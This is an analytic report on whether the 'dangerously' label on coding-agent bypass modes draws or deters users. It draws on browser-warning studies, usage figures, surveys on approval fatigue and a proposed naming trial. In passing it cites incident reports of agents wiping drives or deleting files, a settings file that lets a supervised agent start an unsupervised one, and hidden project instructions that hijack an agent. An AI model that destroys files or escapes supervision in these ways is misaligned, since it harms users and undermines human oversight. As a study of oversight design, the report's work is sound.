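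However, this kind of study was unlikely to detect attraction, because there was little room for a warning to raise the share of people who went on to the page. The same was true of the trigger-warning experiment where so few people avoided the material. A warning might still make some people more eager to see the page, or lead them to talk about it or come back later, and a count of clicks would miss this. Click-through rates also leave out anyone who has switched the protection off, which is the closest thing in a browser to using a bypass mode. Almuhimedi and colleagues say one reason Chrome lets people past malware warnings is that a determined user might otherwise turn off the whole service or open the site in another browser.

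Comparing two warnings avoids the ceiling problem, because either version could do worse. The drawing of a policeman came closest to a boomerang effect, raising the click-through rate by one percentage point, but the traffic light raised it by almost as much. Neither increase was statistically significant under the strict threshold the researchers used because they were making several comparisons. Reactance against an authority figure might explain the policeman result, but it would explain the traffic light result less easily. The drawing of a criminal reduced the rate slightly, possibly by frightening people.

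Technically skilled users click through warnings more often. Akhawe and Felt guess that these users may be curious about the blocked sites or feel patronised by the warnings, but they did not measure either feeling.

The experiments are more informative about how much wording matters. Rewriting Chrome's whole SSL warning changed adherence by about one percentage point. In one version of the YouTube survey, Almuhimedi and colleagues began with a paragraph about malicious software and called the screen a "warning" instead of a "red page". In that version, 31 percent of people said they would go on, compared with 37 percent in the version without these changes, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding "dangerously" to the name of an option is a smaller change than either, which suggests that its average effect is also small. But Chrome users make half of their decisions about SSL warnings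 within about two seconds, so many of them probably never read the text. A developer looking for a way to stop the prompts, by contrast, is likely to read the option's name at least once.

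## How many people use bypass modes, and can the danger label explain it?

Claude Code users start about a quarter of their interactive sessions in bypass mode, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. The mode's best-known name begins with "dangerously", but when developers explain why they stop reviewing an agent's actions, they cite prompts that are too frequent or too familiar, not the appeal of danger.

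### What Anthropic's figures count

Anthropic published the figures in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It was arguing that its automated classifier is safer than manual approval, so it had a reason to choose numbers that make manual approval look bad. The figures still seem to be the most detailed usage data any maker of a coding agent has released.

| Figure | What it counts |
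|---|---|
| 25% | Interactive sessions that start in bypass mode |
| 97% | Permission prompts that users approve |
| 49.5% | Active command-line users who have written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt |
| 62% | Users who have used bypass mode or have clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command |

The 25 percent is a share of sessions, so it doesn't show how many people use the mode. Suppose 100 people use Claude Code. If 90 of them start 10 sessions a month with the prompts on, and the other 10 start 30 a month in bypass mode, then 10 percent of users account for 25 percent of sessions (300 of 1,200). The share would also be 25 percent if all 100 people used bypass mode for one session in four.

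The 25 percent figure also covers only interactive sessions, which leaves out automated runs where nobody is there to answer a prompt. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the sessions ran inside a container, as the company recommends, so some of that 25 percent may come from careful people following the instructions.

The 62 percent includes both people who use bypass mode and everyone who has clicked "don't ask again". Someone who clicked that once, for a command that runs tests, counts as much as someone who never sees a prompt. The figure therefore shows only that at most 62 percent of users have tried bypass mode, and the true share could be far lower.

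The rules behind the 49.5 percent vary in how much they allow. About 5 percent of active command-line users let the agent run any shell command. Another 43 percent allow every command that starts an interpreter, a program such as Python that runs whatever code it receives. Anthropic considers the two kinds of rule practically the same, because an agent that can run any Python script can do almost anything a shell command could. In June 2026, the share of users with at least one rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

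### Are people reading the prompts?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Users accepted 93 percent of prompts at the time, compared with 97 percent in the August figures.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97. Anthropic notes that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read some dialogs. But a user might reject a plan just to change a detail, while there is seldom a reason to refuse a command that runs the tests.

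Other evidence does point to inattention. In an experiment Anthropic commissioned, most of the 1,053 paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined how people review agent-written pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65 percent approved more over time and 35 percent approved less. Their comments fitted habituation better than growing, justified trust in the agents.

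In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents about seven types of action, from installing software to reading secrets. Of these developers, 64 percent said they often approved at least one type without close review, as did 61 percent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. This was most common for internet access and connections to outside tools (36 percent) and least common for reading sensitive files (21 percent), so developers seem to save some attention for riskier requests.

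### Other coding agents

No comparable share of users or sessions seems to be public for Codex, Cursor or GitHub Copilot. The closest evidence from another maker is *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), which describes three ways that Codex users respond to frequent prompts. Some switch to Full Access, which removes both the sandbox and the prompts. Others write very broad rules, or approve commands they don't fully understand.

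They give no figure for Full Access but found that a "sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with `python`. One settings file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, so the supervised agent could start another agent with no supervision.

The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on GitHub. Of these, 14.5 percent let the agent run any Python script without asking, and 22.2 percent let it use `rm`, which deletes files. Only 1.1 percent had a rule forbidding anything. These percentages are lower than Anthropic's, but UpGuard counted project files, while Anthropic counted people, who may have many projects. Developers normally keep these files out of public repositories, so those who published them may not be typical.

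Survey results suggest more cautious use. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports on an April 2026 survey of about 1,100 people, in which 36 percent said they never let agents work without intervention and 24 percent said they rarely did. Only 6 percent mostly left agents alone for long periods. These results don't contradict Anthropic's 25 percent, because the survey covered all kinds of agents, including those outside software development, and a developer can turn off the prompts and still watch the screen.

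### The reasons developers give

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 more. Of those surveyed, 107 answered the questions about permissions. The study asked how people handle permission requests in general, not just why they use a bypass mode.

Some interviewees complained that there were too many requests. One said that clicking something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time, and sometimes went straight to bypassing permissions. Another said it was impossible to go through all the requests.

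According to Salerno and colleagues, familiarity was the main thing that made people less careful. Of the survey respondents, 33.6 percent said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6 percent approved requests by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing similar requests again and again. Others blamed deadlines. One described having three hours to deliver something and not reading anything the agent produced.

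A controlled environment gave some people a better reason to supervise the agent less. Three interviewees paid less attention when the agent worked in one, and 82.2 percent of the survey respondents said they were more willing to grant permission there. However, 22.4 percent refused to give blanket permission and preferred the agent to ask each time.

The percentages may not apply to developers in general, because the researchers recruited people through their own contacts, social media and online forums, and more than half of the survey respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil. The share who said they read permission requests carefully, 47.7 percent, is also probably too high, since people tend to overstate their care.

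Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) give a similar explanation in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. They write that people who enable automatic approval accept the risk because the alternative is to answer hundreds of prompts per session. They studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026 and covering 13 tools. In 158 of them an agent had done confirmed harm, such as wiping an entire drive, and the rest described attacks or weaknesses. Automatic approval was one of the causes in 80 reports.

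In 31 reports, some of which are also among the 80, a prompt didn't give the user enough information to make a decision. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script could contain anything. If reading a prompt carefully doesn't reveal whether the command is safe, the user loses less protection by skipping it than it seems.

The 80 reports are about 28 percent of the total, close to the 25 percent of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode. The two percentages aren't comparable, so their closeness isn't evidence that the mode is no more dangerous than manual approval. Zhong and colleagues counted reports from many tools, including weaknesses that had harmed nobody, and people don't report every accident. To work out the risk, one would need to know how many sessions with and without automatic approval led to harm.

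A few individual accounts show how many approval prompts users can face. In Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with VS Code 1.111 Autopilot Preview* (2026), an agent with default settings stopped for approval nine times in one early test and 13 times in another. A commenter on a January 2026 forum post titled *--dangerously-skip-permissions* reported 100 requests an hour from Claude Code and admitted to approving them without looking closely. At 15 seconds each, understanding those requests would take 25 minutes of every hour.

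Most of those requests would turn out to be harmless. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI, of which 720 would have interrupted the user in manual mode. An automated reviewer checked those 720 instead and refused seven. If its decisions were right, a user would have approved about 100 requests for each one worth refusing.

### Does anyone say the danger attracted them?

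None of the developers quoted in these studies gives the danger label as a reason for using a bypass mode. The forum post lists three reasons that people worried about AI safety might give for letting coding agents run unrestricted. They may think that today's agents aren't dangerous yet, that the benefits outweigh the risks, or that precautions with current models are pointless because only a far more capable system could cause a catastrophe. All three are reasons to accept or dismiss the danger. Another commenter uses the mode only inside an isolated container.

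Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, and 175 people gave usable answers. Most wanted autonomy to be less dangerous. Two-thirds wanted agents to be more reliable, and 59 percent wanted to be able to see, limit or undo what agents do.

The closest thing to evidence that the danger label attracts users is a February 2026 request for a *True YOLO Mode* in Google's Antigravity. The user had already turned on two settings and installed an extension, but confirmation dialogs kept appearing. They cited Claude Code's `--dangerously-skip-permissions` as a model and argued that "power users who understand the risks" should have the same choice. The phrase "power users" may reflect a little pride, which would fit the idea that a dangerous option confers status, but the request is almost entirely about getting rid of the dialogs.

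This is weak evidence against attraction. Salerno and colleagues took their survey's answer options from the interviews, so a motive that no interviewee mentioned could appear only if a respondent wrote it in. Even if 15 percent of practitioners felt drawn to the danger and all of them would admit it, there would be about a 5 percent chance (0.85 to the power of 18) that none of the 18 interviewees would mention it. People may also not know that a label influenced them, or may prefer to give a researcher another reason, such as being busy.

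Evidence that the label deters people is also lacking. Salerno and colleagues quote an interviewee who became more cautious because of "horror stories" about agents, but they quote nobody who says the word "dangerously" put them off.

Wu and colleagues did find one pattern that looks like a forbidden-fruit effect. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents (odds ratio 2.76, 95 percent confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78), so it probably isn't due only to heavy users hearing about more problems and getting more prompts. The researchers suggest that some developers may watch the agent as it works instead of studying each request. The survey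 can't show whether people learned of the problems before or after they formed the habit, and it concerned prompts, not bypass modes. It does suggest that telling developers about the danger may not be enough to make them careful.

There is therefore much better evidence that prompts lead people to use bypass mode than that the label attracts them. Auto mode can help test these explanations because it removes most of the prompts and doesn't have an alarming name. If people used bypass mode to escape the prompts, many should switch to auto mode and stay there, whereas people who liked the danger should be less interested. Gusto, a company that adopted auto mode, told Anthropic that prompts had been driving its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. Anthropic's 25 percent figure dates from just before 14 August, when it made auto mode the default for most individual users and small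 teams. A newer figure would help, but it wouldn't be conclusive, because many people keep whatever default they get.

### Why these figures can't isolate the label

Even if the push could explain all use of bypass mode, the label could still have an effect. Anthropic offered the same names to everyone, so there is no comparison group of Claude Code users who saw only a neutral one. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* also reports that heavy use has grown with experience, and a label that stayed the same can't explain that growth.

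Claude Code's permission rules offer a partial comparison. A rule such as `Bash(python:*)` gives the agent almost as much freedom to run commands as bypass mode does, but contains no danger word. About 48 percent of active command-line users have a rule this broad, so evidently many people will give up the protection without a danger label to attract them. The label may even deter some of them from using bypass mode, leading them to write a rule instead. But people can also drift into a broad rule one request at a time, and a rule leaves the prompts for editing files in place.

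Comparing products is no better, partly because some give users more reason to bypass approval than others. According to Zhong and colleagues, Claude Code asks before changing files in the user's project, while Codex and Cursor don't, so Claude Code users see more prompts. Defaults differ too. Techzine's *VS Code 1.124 Autopilot enabled by default smarter agents* reports that Microsoft turned on Autopilot, a neutrally named mode that works without step-by-step approval, for all users of its code editor.

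Sometimes one product has several names for nearly the same thing. In VS Code, users can turn on automatic approval by typing either `/autoApprove` or `/yolo`, according to GitHub (2026). Comparing them removes most of the usual differences, because both commands go in the same box and do the same thing, but users who choose `/yolo` may be more daring to begin with. The same problem affects Codex, where OpenAI calls the setting `danger-full-access` on the command line and Full Access elsewhere.

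### A trial of three names

A randomised trial could isolate the label's effect by giving each of three groups a different name for the same flag. One group could get `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, a second `--skip-permissions`, and a third a name that states a consequence, such as `--skip-permissions-may-delete-files`. The third name is worth including because the research on consumer warnings suggests that warning of a specific harm may deter people more than a vague warning.

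The groups should differ only in the name they see for the mode. New users would be the best participants, since existing users already know the old name. Participants should pick the mode from a menu, because the longest name might put people off if they had to type it.

Some users would still paste a command from a tutorial that uses the name assigned to another group. The program should accept it, and the researchers should count those users in their original group, because otherwise the groups would no longer be random. Counting them this way makes the measured effect smaller. If a fifth of users effectively saw the wrong name and responded to it, a real difference of 5 points would be measured as 4.

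The trial would need four measurements.

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Activation | Share of users who switch the mode on within 30 days |
| Continued use | Share who still use it in the third month |
| Use outside a sandbox | Share who run it where the program detects no container or other isolation |
| Harm | Share who lose files, leak secrets or suffer other serious damage that they didn't ask for |

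Activation alone could mislead, since a label might change how long or where people use the mode without changing how many try it.

Harm is the hardest to measure, because victims don't always notice it. Among the reports Zhong and colleagues studied that made clear whether and when the user noticed the damage, 10 percent of users discovered it late and 8 percent never did. The researchers would therefore need to examine session records as well as complaints. Anthropic has used a model to rate how severe the harm in a session was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action, and that method might work here.

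All four shares should be shares of everyone in the group, not just those who turned the mode on. Suppose, as an invented example, that each group has 1,000 people. In the danger group, 200 turn the mode on and 20 of them have an accident. In the neutral group, 250 turn it on and 22 of them have an accident. The accident rate among users of the mode is higher with the danger label (10 percent against 8.8 percent), perhaps because the label deterred the most careful people. But the label still prevented two accidents per 1,000 people.

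### How many users would the trial need?

The number depends on how small an effect the researchers want to be able to detect. For two groups of equal size, a standard approximation is:

users per group ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people in each group who use the mode. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, so a label with no effect would seem to have one in 5 percent of trials. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting the effect if it exists, at 80 percent.

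Anthropic's 25 percent can serve as a rough baseline, although it counts sessions and the trial would count people. To detect a rise from 25 to 27 percent:

7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.1971) / 0.02² ≈ 7,500 users per group

New wording alone improved adherence to Chrome's SSL warning by 1.2 points, the smallest of the three effects in the table.

| Effect of the label | Users per group | Users per group to detect an equally large difference between novices and experts |
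|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,250 | 5,000 |
| 2 points | 7,500 | 30,000 |
| 1.2 points | 21,000 | 83,000 |

The numbers in the last column are four times those in the column before. If half the users are novices and half are experts, researchers have to estimate the label's effect separately in each half, which doubles the variance (the square of the typical error) of each estimate. Subtracting one estimate from the other adds their variances, which doubles it again. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of users, so restoring the original precision takes four times as many users. If only a fifth of users were experts, it would take more than six times as many.

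Comparing all three pairs of labels would call for a stricter significance level, which would raise the required sample from 7,500 to about 10,000 users per group. If a fifth of users responded to the wrong name, the 7,500 would rise to nearly 12,000. A higher baseline would also increase the required sample somewhat. If half of users use the mode, detecting a 2-point effect takes about 9,800 users per group.

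Detecting a difference in harm would take far more people, because serious harm is presumably rare. If 1 percent of users in one group and 0.8 percent in another suffered serious harm, the trial would need about 35,000 users per group. A trial large enough to detect a difference in activation could therefore show that a label reduced use but leave it unclear whether anyone was safer.

Researchers would have to count people, not sessions. Someone who starts 40 sessions in bypass mode has probably made one decision, or a few, so counting each session as a separate decision would make the result look much more certain than it is.

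The makers of the most popular coding agents have enough users for such a trial, but outside researchers would struggle to run one. Wu and colleagues recruited for five weeks and received 583 survey submissions, of which only 203 passed their checks for bots, duplicates and careless answers.

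## Do novices and experts respond differently?

The word "dangerously" might frighten beginners and tempt experts, or the reverse, even if it had no effect on average. No published study has tested the same danger label on both groups. Related evidence is hard to combine because researchers define "expert" differently.

Some studies measure general technical skill, such as the ability to read a shell command. Others measure experience with a particular tool, for example by counting someone's Claude Code sessions, or knowledge of a particular risk, such as prompt injection. These don't always go together. A veteran programmer may be new to Claude Code, while a marketing manager with 800 sessions may not know what `rm` does, and both may be unfamiliar with prompt injection.

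### Experience with the tool

People turn off approval prompts more often as they gain experience, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for users who had reached 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work that follows one instruction. Anthropic sees this as a change in supervision style, from approving each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

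Some of the increase may simply come from turning off the prompts, because a user who can no longer refuse an action has to interrupt to stop it. Suppose people always interrupted a fixed percentage of turns with prompts (p) and another fixed percentage without them (w), whatever their experience. If all sessions had the same number of turns, then:

new users: 0.8p + 0.2w = 5

experienced users: 0.6p + 0.4w = 9

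The solution is p = 1 and w = 21. It seems unlikely that people interrupt 21 times as often without prompts as with them, so experienced users probably intervene more in at least one kind of session.

But they may not be watching for danger. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical context (32 percent). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). Stopping a harmful action was not among the five most common reasons, though some of the corrections may have stopped one. Interrupting is also a poor defence against an action that takes less than a second, such as deleting a folder.

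Another possibility is that users have learned, correctly, that the agent seldom needs checking. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic also argues that the gradual rise in automatic approval suggests that users' trust grew steadily. But habituation is also gradual, as the app store experiment showed, so the rise could reflect either.

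The experiment with paid testers is better evidence of habit. Anthropic reports that the testers blocked 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The commands were no safer late in the session, so any trust the testers had developed in the agent by then was misplaced. However, they were not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than they would be with their own work.

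Finally, cautious users may have dropped out. The February study covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it 152 days later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged almost five a day. These people may have differed from other users from the start.

Dropout could account for the whole rise in automatic approval, even if no user changed their behaviour. For example, 20 of every 100 new users might always turn off the prompts, while the other 80 never do. If 10 of the 20 and 15 of the 80 reach 750 sessions, the share of users working without prompts rises from 20 to 40 percent (10 of 25). Users who turn off the prompts would have to be about 2.7 times as likely as the others to reach 750 sessions. That is conceivable, because an agent that needs no approvals makes it easier to run several sessions at once.

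Dropout alone doesn't explain the interruptions so easily, because it would again require people to interrupt about 21 times as often without prompts. Of these explanations, only a change in supervision style directly predicts both trends, but the others could all contribute. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, which may also have mattered because new users needed time to find the setting they preferred. To separate the explanations, Anthropic would have to follow the same people from their first session and report how those who left had behaved.

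Personality could also matter. Wu and colleagues cite a survey of 448 Microsoft developers in which those with more AI experience and those with more tolerance for risk accepted more autonomy. A developer who likes taking risks might both use agents heavily and turn off the prompts, even if experience itself had no effect.

### Technical skill

Browser data offers a rough test of whether technically skilled people ignore more warnings. Akhawe and Felt couldn't measure skill directly, so they compared users by operating system and release channel. Linux users are often thought to be more technical than Windows users, and nightly versions of a browser, which change daily and can be unstable, are meant for advanced users and developers.

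This table shows the share of warnings that each group clicked through.

| Warning | Windows | Linux | Standard version | Nightly version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox malware | 7.1% | 18.2% | 7.2% | 7.1% |
| Firefox phishing | 8.9% | 34.8% | 9.1% | 25.9% |
| Firefox SSL | 32.5% | 58.7% | 32.2% (beta) | 43.0% |
| Chrome malware | 23.5% | 13.9% | 23.2% | 54.8% |
| Chrome phishing | 17.9% | 31.0% | 18.0% | 20.4% |
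| Chrome SSL | 71.1% | 64.2% | 70.2% | 74.0% |

Linux users clicked through four of the six warnings more often than Windows users did. Nightly users clicked through four warnings clearly more often than users of the standard or beta version, and the other two at similar rates. Some of the differences are large, but the pattern is inconsistent. For example, Linux users ignored Firefox's malware warning more often than Windows users did, but ignored Chrome's less often. The Firefox SSL figure for Linux is based on only 58 warnings.

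Some of the differences may reflect the actual risk each group faces. Little malware targets Linux, so a Linux user has some reason to ignore a malware warning. But Linux gives no extra protection against phishing, and Linux users clicked through Firefox's phishing warning almost four times as often as Windows users. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled people may be less averse to risk or more confident their computers are secure.

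Akhawe and Felt also acknowledge that they only assumed that people who use early versions are more skilled. Someone who volunteers to test an unstable browser may just be more adventurous. Some of these users may visit dangerous sites on purpose. Akhawe and Felt removed a few apparent malware researchers from the Chrome data, but couldn't do so for Firefox. A web developer may also see an SSL warning on a test server they set up, where it is safe to continue.

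The browser data gives some reason to expect that a danger label would deter technical people less than others, but no reason to expect that it would attract them. Even users of Chrome's nightly builds turned back at 45 percent of malware warnings.

### Knowing the risk

Knowledge of computer security seems to affect people's responses to warnings differently from general skill. Akhawe and Felt describe an interview study in which advanced users said they wouldn't click through an SSL warning on a bank's website, whereas novices said they would. The 10 advanced users had all studied or worked on computer security or privacy, while the 20 novices had not taken a college course in computer security. The interviewers showed them five computer warnings and asked what a friend who wasn't good with computers should do.

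Six novices reasoned that a bank's website should be safe because banks have good security. The advanced users agreed that banks have good security, but saw that the site might not belong to the bank. Sixteen novices said something incorrect about security certificates, and several thought a certificate proved that a site had no viruses.

Novices also misjudged which action was safer. Seven thought saving an email attachment was more dangerous than opening it, because saving would put the file on the computer permanently. Advanced users preferred to save it so they could scan it for malware before opening it. A warning that said only "this file may be dangerous" could therefore have led a careful novice to open the file.

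About half of the novices thought the warnings were a good thing, and the rest were neutral. This is slight evidence that warnings provoke little reactance in beginners, though people may be more polite about a warning in an interview than when it interrupts their work.

The results don't necessarily conflict with the browser data. Someone can be comfortable with Linux without knowing how attackers impersonate a bank. People may also give a friend more cautious advice than they follow themselves, and 30 interviews are too few to estimate how common these beliefs are.

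The equivalent mistake with a coding agent might be to assume that only the agent's own errors are dangerous. A programmer who believes this could feel safe running the agent without permission prompts on a small task, even if the project came from a stranger and contained hidden instructions. Adding "dangerously" to the mode's name wouldn't correct that belief.

Hearing about accidents may not correct it either. Among the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, those who knew of problems with agents were less careful about approvals than the rest. But the survey measured only whether developers knew of problems, and someone can know that an agent once deleted a person's files without knowing which commands or projects make that likely.

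### People who don't write software for a living

People who aren't programmers now use coding agents too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from around 235,000 people, using an AI model to infer each user's occupation and rate their expertise at the task. The rating was for knowledge of the subject rather than coding skill, so an accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if they knew exactly which accounting rules a script had to follow.

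People without software jobs did almost as well as those with them. Of their sessions that produced code, 29 percent ended in success confirmed by evidence such as passing tests, compared with 34 percent for software workers. Expertise at the task mattered more. Across all sessions, the rate was 15 percent for novices and 28 to 33 percent for people rated intermediate or higher. The model rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so a session that went badly may have made its user look less expert.

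These results measure whether people got work done, not whether they avoided harm. A lawyer who builds a script to find missing clauses in a folder of contracts, one of Anthropic's examples, can check whether it found them, but that doesn't help the lawyer judge a permission prompt containing a shell command. An agent could also send a confidential contract to the wrong place and then pass every test, and the session would look like a success.

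Task expertise may even make people more tempted to turn off the prompts. One instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with 5 for a novice. In Manual mode, more actions usually mean more interruptions, so an expert has more to gain from a bypass mode, whatever it is called.

Novices also abandoned 19 percent of the sessions that ran into trouble without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. This makes it more plausible that the people who reach 750 sessions are a selected group, although abandoning a session isn't the same as abandoning the product.

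### Letting novices write their own rules

One way to help people who can't read shell commands is to ask them about consequences instead. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 Americans who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as sorting email and booking a ride to the airport. Eleven were necessary for the tasks. The other seven were overreach, meaning nobody had asked for them, and included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, deleting an old work timesheet and reading private messages.

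One group had to allow or deny every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed eight routine actions and passed the other ten, including all the overreach, to the user. The third group wrote their own rules before the day began, telling the assistant to go ahead, ask first or never act for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

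| Group | People | Average number of prompts | Overreach actions that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved each action | 34 | 18.0 | 96 of 238 (40%) |
| AI model reviewed first | 44 | 10.0 | 142 of 308 (46%) |
| Wrote their own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 148 of 245 (60%) |

The people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action (95 percent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the AI reviewer, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

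Of the 140 rules, 114 required the assistant to ask first, 16 prohibited the action and only 10 allowed the assistant to go ahead without asking. But when the assistant asked about an overreach action, people in this group said yes 67 percent of the time. As a result, a person had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran, and the other 15 ran automatically under a rule.

Private information is the clearest case. None of the tasks required the assistant to read bank transactions or private messages, so a "never" rule would not have stopped it from completing any of them. Only 10 of the 35 people chose that rule, while 23 chose to be asked. When the assistant asked those 23 whether it could read their private messages, 17 agreed, compared with 12 of 34 in the group asked to approve every action.

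It isn't clear why writing rules made people more permissive. The strictest people had blocked some actions in advance and never saw prompts for them, which raises the approval rate for the remaining prompts. Yan counted those blocked actions too, so this can't explain the 20-point gap. Perhaps people felt they had already been careful, or remembered asking the assistant to check with them and took its question as a sign that it was behaving well. Fatigue is a poor explanation, since the people who wrote rules saw fewer prompts than those who approved everything.

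One weakness of the design is that Yan added people to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, to bring its size closer to that of the other groups. But among the 94 people who were randomly assigned, the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points. The money and messages were also imaginary, and overreach is not necessarily harmful, since someone who approved $12 of travel insurance may have wanted it. Still, some people contradicted what they had said before the day began about how the assistant should handle similar actions. In 56 cases, someone in the rule-writing group had said "never" and later got a prompt for the action. They approved it in 24 of those cases.

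Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, even though the amount of overreach differed between them. A beginner's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether a setting protects them. The experiment included no software professionals and no danger label, so it can't show whether experts would have written firmer rules or whether a warning would have changed anyone's answer.

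### What each group needs from a label

The needs in this table are inferences. The last column gives the nearest evidence for each.

| User | What they may not realise | What a label should add | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New to software | What a command could do to their files or accounts | An ordinary consequence, such as "can delete your files", and a safer option | Novices in the interviews misjudged which action was safe |
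| Skilled programmer, new to agents | That text in a project can take control of the agent | The source of the danger, not just its existence | Knowledge of security and general skill seem to have different effects |
| Frequent user of the agent | That today's project is riskier than yesterday's | Which protections are missing in this session | Testers blocked fewer dangerous commands after many prompts |
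| Security specialist | Exactly which checks the mode removes | A precise list of what stays on and what goes off | None that tests labels |

The claim that "dangerously" deters beginners more than experts is also an inference. Beginners know less about the mode, and experts are more likely to understand the danger already, so the word should influence beginners more. But beginners may copy the whole command from a tutorial without considering what it means.

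We can't tell from the developer surveys whether novices and experts respond differently, partly because few beginners took part. Only about 10 percent of the people Salerno and colleagues surveyed had two years or less of professional experience, and the study didn't include the lawyers and accountants who now use coding agents.

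## How should a bypass mode be named and described?

Programmers put danger words in names long before coding agents existed. The words don't seem to have kept people away from tools they found useful, though nobody has measured how much people would have used the tools without those words. The evidence is better for messages that explain the problem and offer a safer alternative. A danger word may still be useful because it makes a risky choice easier to find later.

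### Danger words in programming

React, a popular library for building web pages, has an option called `dangerouslySetInnerHTML` that inserts raw HTML, the code that browsers turn into a page. HTML from a stranger may contain a malicious script that runs in other visitors' browsers. According to *Dangerously Set innerHTML*, an early page of React's documentation, the name is "intentionally chosen to be frightening", and programmers should have to state their intent when they do something unsafe. The option also accepts only text wrapped in a special object, so if a programmer passes it a visitor's username by mistake, nothing appears on the page.

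In *Rename dangerouslySetInnerHTML*, the React contributor syranide (2014) suggested alternatives such as `dangerousInnerHTML`. Another programmer preferred `rawHTML`, arguing that the option isn't dangerous if a program has already removed any harmful code. A third replied that matches and motorcycles are dangerous even though people can use them safely. He added that the many people who paste code from the internet without understanding it are the ones who should see the word "danger". Nobody in the discussion offered any data. React's maintainers closed the proposal for inactivity in 2017 without changing the name.

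Java's `Unsafe` class spread even though it had a discouraging name, carried an official warning and was awkward to access. It lets a program use memory without Java's normal checks, and a mistake can crash the program. Pressler and Buckley write in *JEP 471* (2024) that when the class appeared in 2002, its designers assumed that only Java's own developers would use it. But developers of other libraries wanted its power and speed, and some people copied unnecessary uses of it from online forums. Since 2006 the Java compiler has displayed a warning about the class that programmers can't turn off.

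*Use at Your Own Risk* (Mastrangelo, Ponzanelli and colleagues) analysed 86,479 Java packages downloaded in 2015. About 1 percent used `Unsafe` directly, as did 3 percent of the 1,000 packages with the most dependents, and 25 percent depended on it directly or indirectly. The name may have deterred the people who saw it fairly well, since few packages used `Unsafe` directly and a neutral name might have attracted more. But most of the affected programmers had only chosen a library and had no reason to see the name.

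The Java team is removing the memory functions in stages, because safe replacements exist. Meanwhile, programs that use the functions trigger a new warning, which people can silence with a command-line option. A developer on OpenJDK's bug tracker predicts that most Java applications will just add that option. *What the sun.misc.Unsafe Misery Teaches Us*, a blog post from jOOQ, which makes a Java library, advises designers that "all disclaimers won't work".

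The Rust programming language's compiler prevents many memory errors, and programmers must write `unsafe` around any code where they take over that responsibility. In January 2023, 21,506 of the 103,516 packages in Rust's main repository (21 percent) used it, according to *Is unsafe an Achilles' Heel?* (2023). Earlier counts cited in *A Mixed-Methods Study on the Implications of Unsafe Rust* (2024) were 29 and 23.6 percent, but the methods differed, so the figures don't establish a decline. The same paper mentions research finding that some people used unsafe code unnecessarily because they wanted more speed, and others because they didn't know a safer alternative existed. A danger word can't help the second group unless they are also told what the alternative is.

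Use of `unsafe` in the operating system Tock has stayed low and steady for a decade, while the system's core has grown considerably. *Tock* (2026) attributes this to continuous maintenance and reports that banning `unsafe` in some packages gave developers clear guidance. In the packages that allowed it, developers often found new ways to use it.

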